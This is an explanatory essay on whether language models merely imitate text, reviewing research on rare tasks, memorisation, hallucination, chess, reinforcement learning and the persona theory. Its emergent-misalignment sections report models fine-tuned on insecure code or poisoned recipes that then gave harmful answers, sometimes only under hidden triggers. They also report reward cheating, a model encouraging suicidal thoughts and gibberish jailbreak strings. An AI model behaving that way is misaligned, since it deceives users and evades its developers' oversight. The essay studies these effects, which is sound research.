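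### Reasoning models and rare tasks

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on this model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. The gap returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shift ciphers of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse on 12 when the answer was unlikely.

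The likelihood of the answer still made a large difference to o1's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. o1 also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, and more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy on the two was almost equal. McCoy and colleagues suggest that any system trained on statistical prediction is biased towards generating likely text, and that o1 may also be biased towards chains of reasoning that lead to plausible answers.

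A small test in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) fits the second suggestion. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly, but its written reasoning repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because it made no sense in English. That doubt is reasonable if most coded messages make sense. R1 also failed all five attempts to encode a message with a shift of 3, even though it could produce correct intermediate steps.

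*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on copying strings of 1,000 letters, each made by repeating a short block of a's and b's and then flipping some letters at random. To copy a flipped letter, a model has to go against the pattern in the rest of the string. The models struggled with the task, but Gemini ran at a low thinking level and Qwen with thinking turned off, so the result is limited evidence about models that reason at length.

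*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on 80 programming problems. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any of the rarely used languages was 11.2%, in Befunge-98, where a program is laid out on a two-dimensional grid. The paper attributes the drop to leaving the pretraining distribution. But these languages are also awkward for people, often by design, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty, unlike the one between shifts of 2 and 3.

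The low scores also depended on how the models worked. A later paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), used the same benchmark and found that coding agents adapt by metaprogramming, or writing code that generates or manipulates other code. These agents use their skill in a common language to make up for their lack of practice in a rare one, which is hard to explain under the strong form of the imitation reading.

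Only tests on base models can show what pretraining does by itself. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested seven of them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, checking whether the model gave the grammatical one the higher probability. On one set of passive sentences, accuracy fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. On a set about causative verbs, it hardly changed (73.8% and 74.1%). If the models had only memorised word sequences, rare words should have lowered accuracy on every set. The paper points out that part of the difficulty comes from the individual words. A reader who has hardly ever met a verb may not know whether it can be made passive, even if they understand perfectly how passives work.

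How rare a task can be in the training data and still be learned depends on the model's size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added artificial tasks to pretraining data at controlled frequencies. When each batch contained about one example of a task, the smaller models stopped improving on it one after another while the larger ones kept learning, even when the models had the same loss on general text. A model may therefore fail on a rare task because it lacks capacity, rather than because of a limit of next-token training.

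### How much of the text a model stores

A model that mainly stitched together remembered passages would need the capacity to store them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured this capacity by training models on random strings. These contain no patterns, so a model can lower its loss on them only by storing them. If a trained model can encode a random 1,000-bit string in 400 bits, it has stored 600 bits of the string. As the number of training strings increased, the total stored levelled off at about 3.64 bits per parameter.

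A model with a million parameters could therefore store 1,000 such strings in full, a total of a million bits, but if there were 10,000 strings, it could store only about 364 bits of each. With real text, Morris and colleagues found that models store details of individual passages until they reach capacity, then store fewer of those details and learn patterns that apply across passages. Around the same point they observed double descent, in which a model's loss on new data rises for a while and then falls again.

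*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter, rather than 3.64, for its own family of transformers. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to model size.

If the higher figure holds for Chinchilla, its 70 billion parameters can store about 255 billion bits, or 0.18 bits for each of its 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.85 bits per token, so even if it used all its capacity to memorise exact wording, it could hold only about 6% of the information needed to reproduce its training text. Models don't store text evenly, though, and can recite some passages. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite a study that extracted personal information from a language model and found that larger models were more vulnerable. The capacity limit rules out recitation as a general explanation of what models do, but the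 patterns they learn instead could range from spelling to physics.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) showed that a base model can be expected to produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, even if its training text contains no errors. People often take hallucinations as a sign that a model only imitates, but this problem differs from the 70/30 example, in which the model repeats a mistake that many writers make.

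Their proof compares generating statements with a yes-or-no task. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors picked evenly from E. The task is to say whether each one is valid. A language model can serve as the classifier by answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err is the share of errors among the statements the model generates, and err_IIV is its rate of wrong answers on the yes-or-no task, then

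err ≥ 2 err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates errors at least a tenth of the time. It rejects a valid statement when the model gives that statement a low probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training distribution. A calibrated model also places about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability, which is tiny if errors far outnumber valid statements, so nearly all of the 30% falls on errors.

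The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the difference were large, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down together would lower the loss.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, no classifier can tell the right date from the other 364. The share of facts seen exactly once indicates how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays in a new sample of the same kind will be missing from the first. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. Even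 a model that memorised every birthday it saw once would still have to produce ones it had never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person avoids these errors, but it would fit the training text worse because biographies rarely contain that phrase. Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but it often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers score tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so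 guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

The theorem applies to any predictor that closely matches its training text, even one with an excellent model of the world, because a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from such a model. Hallucinations of this kind are therefore not evidence for the imitation reading. They do show that matching text and avoiding false statements are different objectives, even when all the training text is true.

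### Calibration at the level of meaning

Calibration in Kalai and colleagues' sense concerns the probability of statements, but users care more about whether a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. Researchers can measure this by asking a model the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. On questions where this share is 70%, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time.

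*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, are well calibrated in this sense when they answer directly. The paper's theory is that the token-level calibration that the loss rewards carries over to meanings when a model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers would be distributed.

Post-training can worsen calibration. The paper compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, were better calibrated. A version trained further with direct preference optimisation, which makes the answers people prefer more probable relative to the alternatives, was significantly miscalibrated. Writing out reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics problems, even for base models, probably because a model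 cannot easily predict its final answer before working through the problem.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If a model gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, but its guesses are almost always wrong. Still, the results show that a base model's probabilities reflect more than wording, because the spread of its answers carries information about which of them are true.

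### Which errors point to mere imitation

Any observer with imperfect evidence should lean towards likely answers, whether it imitates text, compresses it or models the world. Someone who hears "a bridge of their owl" on a bad phone line, for example, will probably also take the last word for "own". All four readings therefore predict the effect of answer probability that McCoy and colleagues found, as long as the model is imperfect. The effect shows that the objective affects behaviour that has little to do with predicting web text, but it is not evidence for mere imitation over the other readings.

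The effect of task frequency is stronger evidence, provided the tasks are equally hard. GPT-4's failure on a shift of 2 is good evidence that, when it answered immediately, it relied on letter pairings learned separately for each common shift. This supports the imitation reading for that task and for immediate answers. The gap nearly disappears in o1, which counts against extending the conclusion to everything a pretrained network has learned, because reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives sometimes. But reinforcement learning may also have taught o1 procedures that pretraining had not, and comparing scores before and after it cannot separate these two effects.

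## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so learning to predict human text does not necessarily limit a model to human ability. The imitation reading suggests such a limit because, if pretraining teaches a model to reproduce what people write, the model should at best become as able as the people who wrote its training text.

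### What the prediction task rewards

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used a series of examples to argue that predicting human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. The clearest is a list whose entries each give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and put the result, 8,051, first. A model reading from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the primes reliably. If it can't factor and spreads its probability evenly over all 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first prime is 4.4 bits. If it can factor, and the smaller prime always comes first, it can predict 83 with certainty and its loss is zero. With primes hundreds of digits long, the writer still needs only one multiplication, but nobody knows how to factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable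 time.

Ordinary text contains milder cases in which predicting is harder than writing. Researchers write the results section of a scientific paper after running the experiment and seeing what happened. To predict that section from the methods section, a model would have to know how the experiment turns out, which the researchers did not know in advance. People also spend days polishing text that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

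Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. For example, a pupil who adds 27 and 15 but forgets to carry writes 32. To predict the 32, a model has to infer from the pupil's earlier sums that they forget to carry, then apply that error to the new sum. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can act out someone's mistakes without being equally prone to them.

These examples show that the loss still rewards improvement beyond human ability. As long as text contains regularities that no person can exploit, a model that exploits them gets a lower loss than one that only matches people.

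A trained model may still not reach that level. The network may be too small to do the computation, or gradient descent may fail to find it, as it failed to find the simple plan in the star graphs. Learning to factor may also reduce the loss only slightly, because lists of prime factors make up very little of the web. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't predict the factors of large products.

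### The dispute over "harder"

Yudkowsky's post ends with two stronger claims: that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to both in the comments.

Kulveit argued that human brains also learn by prediction, since part of what they do is predict sensory signals. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything one can understand about the observable universe. His example is a friend who analysed data from the particle collisions that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, and whose brain had to model the combined outcomes of a huge number of them. Without limits on performance, predicting text and predicting sensory signals are about equally hard. Predicting text looks harder only if one compares doing it perfectly with what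 human brains actually achieve.

Yudkowsky replied on the Alignment Forum that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering people who think that training on human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. He agreed that, leaving aside how well people do the tasks they evolved to solve, the text task is not harder in principle than those tasks. Kulveit accepted that there is no ceiling but still thought the original sentence did not support this. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly criticised its title for making a claim about what GPTs are when its examples support only a claim about the task they train on.

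Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed that GPTs could become much smarter than people in the limit, but did not think the difficulty of the prediction task was very informative about a model's ability. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a player who picks at random still wins a third of the time. The difficulty of perfect play is not evidence of that player's skill. Likewise, a model's actual loss, not the lowest possible loss, indicates how capable it is.

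Christiano also asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the internal work it does to predict what people would say, or the human reasoning it reproduces as its prediction. One could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method works better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people use them. He expected a model near the lowest possible loss to have little use for such copying, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that point. Models improve when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that copying human steps matters in practice.

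Whether models think unlike people is therefore an empirical question that the difficulty of the task does not settle. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) offers some evidence from studies of reading. As language models get better at predicting words, their estimates of each word's predictability at first match human reading data more closely, but past a certain point the match gets worse. The paper suggests that this is because of the models' memory, which may far exceed a person's. A better memory would make their predictions less human without necessarily requiring a different kind of reasoning.

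### People as next-token predictors

Language models passed people years ago at next-token prediction, the task that pretraining scores. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same kind of text, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took them about five hours each; they scored between 26% and 32%.

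Part of the gap may exist because the players had not studied how the models' vocabulary divides words into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, but they could not tell whether the players' unfamiliarity with the tokens was the reason.

A single guess also shows only which token a player thinks is most likely, while the loss depends on the probability assigned to the actual next token. People can't state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game. In it, 54 players saw two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one from a small GPT-2, and rated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the ratios of these probabilities to estimate human perplexity. People again did worse than small models, but this result is less certain because the game offered only 11 levels of confidence,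 some players found the scoring confusing, and the estimate is very sensitive to poorly calibrated answers.

These results refute the claim that a model trained on human text can't beat people at the training task, but they are weak evidence about other abilities. GPT-2 predicted text better than people did, yet people wrote more coherent text. A writer needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to estimate how likely the others are, as a predictor does. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than a person does.

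### Chess models that outplay their training data

Users judge an answer or a chess move by its quality, not by how well it matches the training text. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only to predict human play can play better than any of the people it learned from. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on the moves of games from Lichess, a public chess site. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

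The results depended on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before sampling. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and near 0 the most likely option is almost always picked. At temperatures near 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass its training data.

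Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, temperature 1 is not enough. Suppose k players are equally likely to have made the move in any position. The model with the lowest loss then predicts the average q of their move probabilities f₁ to f_k. If R is the expected quality of a player's moves,

R(q) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k

At temperature 1, a model trained to predict many players' moves plays like an average of those players, so it can't outplay the best one. Lowering the temperature changes this by turning the average into a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten worse ones. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 50% of the time and each worse move 5% of the time. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the best move.

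This works only if the players' mistakes differ. If 60% of them make the same mistake, the model near temperature 0 makes it every time. Likewise, in the earlier example where 70% of texts gave the right date and 30% a wrong one, a model sampled near temperature 0 would always give the right date, but it would always give the wrong one if the shares were reversed.

In the experiments, low temperature helped most in a small number of positions. It raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a decisive moment, and that a vote among them removes the blunders they don't share.

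Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1,500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2,000, whereas a player rated 1,000 does resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors. They also found that the moves in the training data became less varied as the rating limit rose. But they could measure this only in positions that occur often, mostly near the start and end of games, and they had only three models to compare. They stress that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

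Before this study, a commenter called titotal had predicted, in reply to Yudkowsky, that a future GPT trained only on human chess games would still lose badly to Stockfish, because it would be learning to play human chess. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, answered that the order of the text matters. If each record states the winner before the moves, one can begin a new record with "White wins" and let the model continue. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

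P(move | win) ∝ P(move) × P(win | move)

If players choose a risky move 60% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose a sound move 40% of the time and win 60% of those, each move leads to a win in 24% of all games. Conditioning on a win therefore lowers the probability of the risky move from 60% to 50%. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play in this way. The chess study does not test this, because its game records put the result after the moves.

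### Selecting and combining what writers know

Cancelling out errors by vote is only one way a model can surpass the people who wrote its training data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two others in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and study all three by training GPT-2 on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. In their test of voting, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. The trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0.

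Real misconceptions tend to be shared, however, so voting may fail. A model can then do better by learning from whoever knows the subject, provided that people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each averages 60% across the two. If 90% of the text in each field comes from its specialist, that text is right

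0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

of the time. A model that reproduces these probabilities is right 84% of the time in both fields and beats both writers, even at temperature 1. The earlier proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that all the experts are equally likely to write about every subject.

The third way is to combine facts known to different writers. If one writer knows which firm a person works for and another knows which city the firm is in, a model trained on both may work out the city where the person works. Minimising the loss on the separate facts does not require this. Abreu and colleagues argue that it can happen if training favours simple solutions and learning to combine facts is simpler than memorising every combination. Such generalisation matters most for new discoveries, and it depends on inductive bias as well as on the data.

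### What reinforcement learning adds

Recent results in mathematics show that language models in general are not limited to human ability. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). The model could not have copied the disproof from human text, since nobody had found one. But systems of this kind are also trained with reinforcement learning and compute for a long time before answering, so the result does not show what pretraining alone contributes.

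Researchers disagree about how much of such ability reinforcement learning creates and how much it brings out of the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that it mostly brings out ability the base model already has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts.

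A simplified example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But its coverage over 256 attempts falls, because the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first.

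Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In most cases, at least one of the base model's solutions was valid. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all of those that the model trained with reinforcement learning could. However, distilled models, which are trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, beat their base models at every number of attempts. The researchers therefore attribute the limit to the reinforcement learning methods they tested, and suggest that longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment might overcome it.

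In a later experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the parts of a model's answers that accounted for its improvement after reinforcement learning. The training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to raise it to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's top choice wherever the models disagreed gave 14.7%, so most of the gain beyond the opening came from the trained model's choice of tokens, not just from less random sampling.

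The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution when the trained model steered it at a few points. Both sides can cite this result, because the base model already had most of the skills it needed but relied on the trained model for another skill, knowing which step to take next.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. Some of the gains came from finishing an answer within the token limit, and others from being right more often once finished. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5% of these apparent gains. The starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the study measures what further reinforcement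 learning adds to such models rather than to a plain base model.

Other work supports the opposite view, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps, which lets a model build complex solutions that were absent before. It cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also supports this view, and Yang cites an earlier report that prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve.

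The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. If a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes it 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, so training arguably only made it more reliable. But a few hundred samples from the base model would almost certainly not include the proof, so a pass@k test at k = 256 would show a new ability, while a test with many millions of attempts would not.

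*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes looking instead at where the successful behaviour comes from. Making an answer more likely when the model can already reach it counts as bringing out an ability. Training that also includes search, tools or interaction with an environment can lead the model to behaviour it would not otherwise have reached, and the credit then belongs to the whole system, not to reinforcement learning alone. Yue, Zhang, Yang and their colleagues measured models that had at most 32 billion parameters and were trained mainly on problems with known answers, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture came from pretraining.

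## Evidence that models simulate the writers and characters of text

To predict most text, a model has to judge who is writing, just as it has to judge how strong the players are to predict the moves of a chess game. On the simulation reading, a pretrained model makes this judgement for any text and then continues as that writer or as a character the writer invented. Researchers have tested this by prompting models, training them further and measuring their activations, and one group did so by changing the pretraining text.

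### How a predictor infers who is writing

The forum essay *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* gives the example of a prompt that begins "NEW YORK—After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". The prompt has the form of a news report, but the event is absurd. From a few quick samples, the essay estimates that code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, assigned about 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

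Bayes' rule shows how a predictor could arrive at such a figure. Suppose 1% of texts that look like news reports are satire, and a satirist is 1,000 times more likely than a reporter to write this opening. The odds on satire are then 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The best prediction for the next token is a weighted average:

P(next) = 0.91 × P(next | satire) + 0.09 × P(next | news)

Each token sampled from this mixture is further evidence about the writer. A token that continues the joke raises the probability of satire towards 1, while a sober one lowers it and may turn the rest into a straight report. The writer is a hidden state, like the choice of coin in the belief-state example, and the model spreads its probability over many possible writers. The essay objects to the word "simulation" partly because the model is not simulating one particular person. Even after many tokens,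 the model may assign nearly all its probability to one newspaper without favouring any member of its staff.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit earlier writers with the general idea. In 2022, Jacob Andreas described language models as models of agents, and Janus wrote about them as simulators. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles.

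Janus's main contribution was to distinguish the model from the characters in its text. The model is like the laws of physics, and the characters are like objects that move according to those laws. The Game of Life has the same distinction between its update rule and a glider. A character may plan, lie or want money, but the model can equally well write a scene in which the plan fails. Pretraining never scores a model on the consequences of its text, so nothing in the objective favours one character's aims over another's.

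Because of this distinction, a base model's poor answer on a test is good evidence about the character that the prompt implied, but weaker evidence about what the model could write after a different prompt.

### Does "simulation" add anything to "prediction"?

In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes doubts that the term "simulator" adds much to the plainer description that the model predicts what token would come next in the training data. Defenders of the term reply that "prediction" tends to obscure two points. First, a single prediction is only a list of probabilities, but repeated sampling produces a process that moves forward in time, in which a character can ask a question and then use the answer. Second, one model can produce many characters with incompatible aims, even within one story, whereas "imitation" usually suggests a copy of a single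 person. Both points follow from next-token prediction, so this part of the dispute is mostly about which word leads to fewer mistakes.

A more serious disagreement concerns what happens inside the network. Some critics take the reading to mean that a model predicts text by retracing the writer's thoughts. Yudkowsky's list of prime factors is a counterexample, since retracing the writer's steps would not help a model that sees the product before the factors. Defenders mostly answer that the state of the simulation is the text so far, that the model is the rule for extending it, and that they claim nothing about the internal mechanism. This makes the claim hard to refute but nearly uninformative, because it applies to any program that generates text one token at a time. A more informative version, which experiments can test, is that the network represents traits of the writer or character,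 such as honesty or expertise, and that its continuation depends on them.

The essay with the Onion example also warns that a good predictor can be a bad simulator. For example, a model could be altered to give a 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in real text, and to write anything at all once that token has appeared. Its loss on real text would rise by only about 0.014 bits per token, but a generated text of 1,000 tokens would contain the extra token with probability 0.99996. Training would remove this flaw, since dropping the token lowers the loss, but the example still shows that a small excess loss does not guarantee that a long generated text resembles anything a person would write.

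### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply the simulation reading to AI assistants. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They illustrate the first claim with a Claude base model's continuation of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of what each of them knows and wants.

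The theory also predicts that further training on a prompt and response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 99% to the Assistant being conscientious and 1% to its being malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer leaves an undisclosed security hole in code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of such code, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%, and after a second, independent example to about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probability would stay at about 1%.

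Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only updates probabilities in this way, because post-training also teaches models new things. As a rough guide, the calculation still predicts their most striking evidence.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without being asked to and without giving a warning. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misaligned behaviour conflicts with what developers and users want. Owain Evans, who took part in the research, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that the model is most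 likely playing a role.

Marks and colleagues describe a harmless parallel in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The old bird names and the old number of states have little in common except that a person from that period would use both.

The theory also explains why changing the prompt can prevent the effect. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned, even though it is trained on the same code. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

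Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment often survives in a hidden form. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told it to write its answers as a Python string. With the same prompt, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not fully remove the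 effect either.

These results fit the idea that a model learns separate characters for separate contexts, since the fishing-trip answers went well beyond poisoned recipes. They fit the explanation of inoculation less well. In models trained with an inoculation prompt, similar statements triggered misaligned behaviour, even when they meant the opposite. Statements with the opposite meaning should not do this if the prompt worked only by changing what the response implied about the character, so the model seems to have partly tied the character to the wording. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

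Something similar happens in more realistic training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work at Anthropic in which a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on its tasks. Standard alignment training then made it safe in chat-like conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Adding documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character eliminated the emergent misalignment.

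### Human habits and shared features

Marks and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that assistants act like characters in the pretraining text. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

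This is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. Anthropic's researchers chose the examples. Most articles about human appetite use the phrase "our ancestors", so a model that only reproduced common phrases would use it too. The paperclip reply shows that a model draws on fiction when a prompt forces it to name a secret goal, but not that it had the goal before the prompt.

Measurements inside the network are more informative because they can link the Assistant to other characters directly. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, looked for features that became more active when GPT-4o was emergently misaligned. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Misaligned behaviour became more common when they strengthened this feature and rarer when they suppressed it. As with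 the edits to Othello-GPT's board, this is good evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the feature.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the activations of three open-weight models as they played 275 character types, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. It identifies a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. Along this direction, the Assistant is close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people of that kind.

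Post-training fixes the persona only loosely. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant along this direction and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range mitigated this.

Marks and colleagues caution that the evidence could look more favourable to their theory than it is if features a model keeps from pretraining are easier for researchers to interpret than ones it learns later. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and many of these related to refusals and similar behaviour. However, a count of features does not show how much each one matters.

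### Evidence that fits less well

Some assistant behaviour is unlike that of any human character. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Certain near-gibberish strings make models comply with requests they would normally refuse, though they would not persuade any ordinary character.

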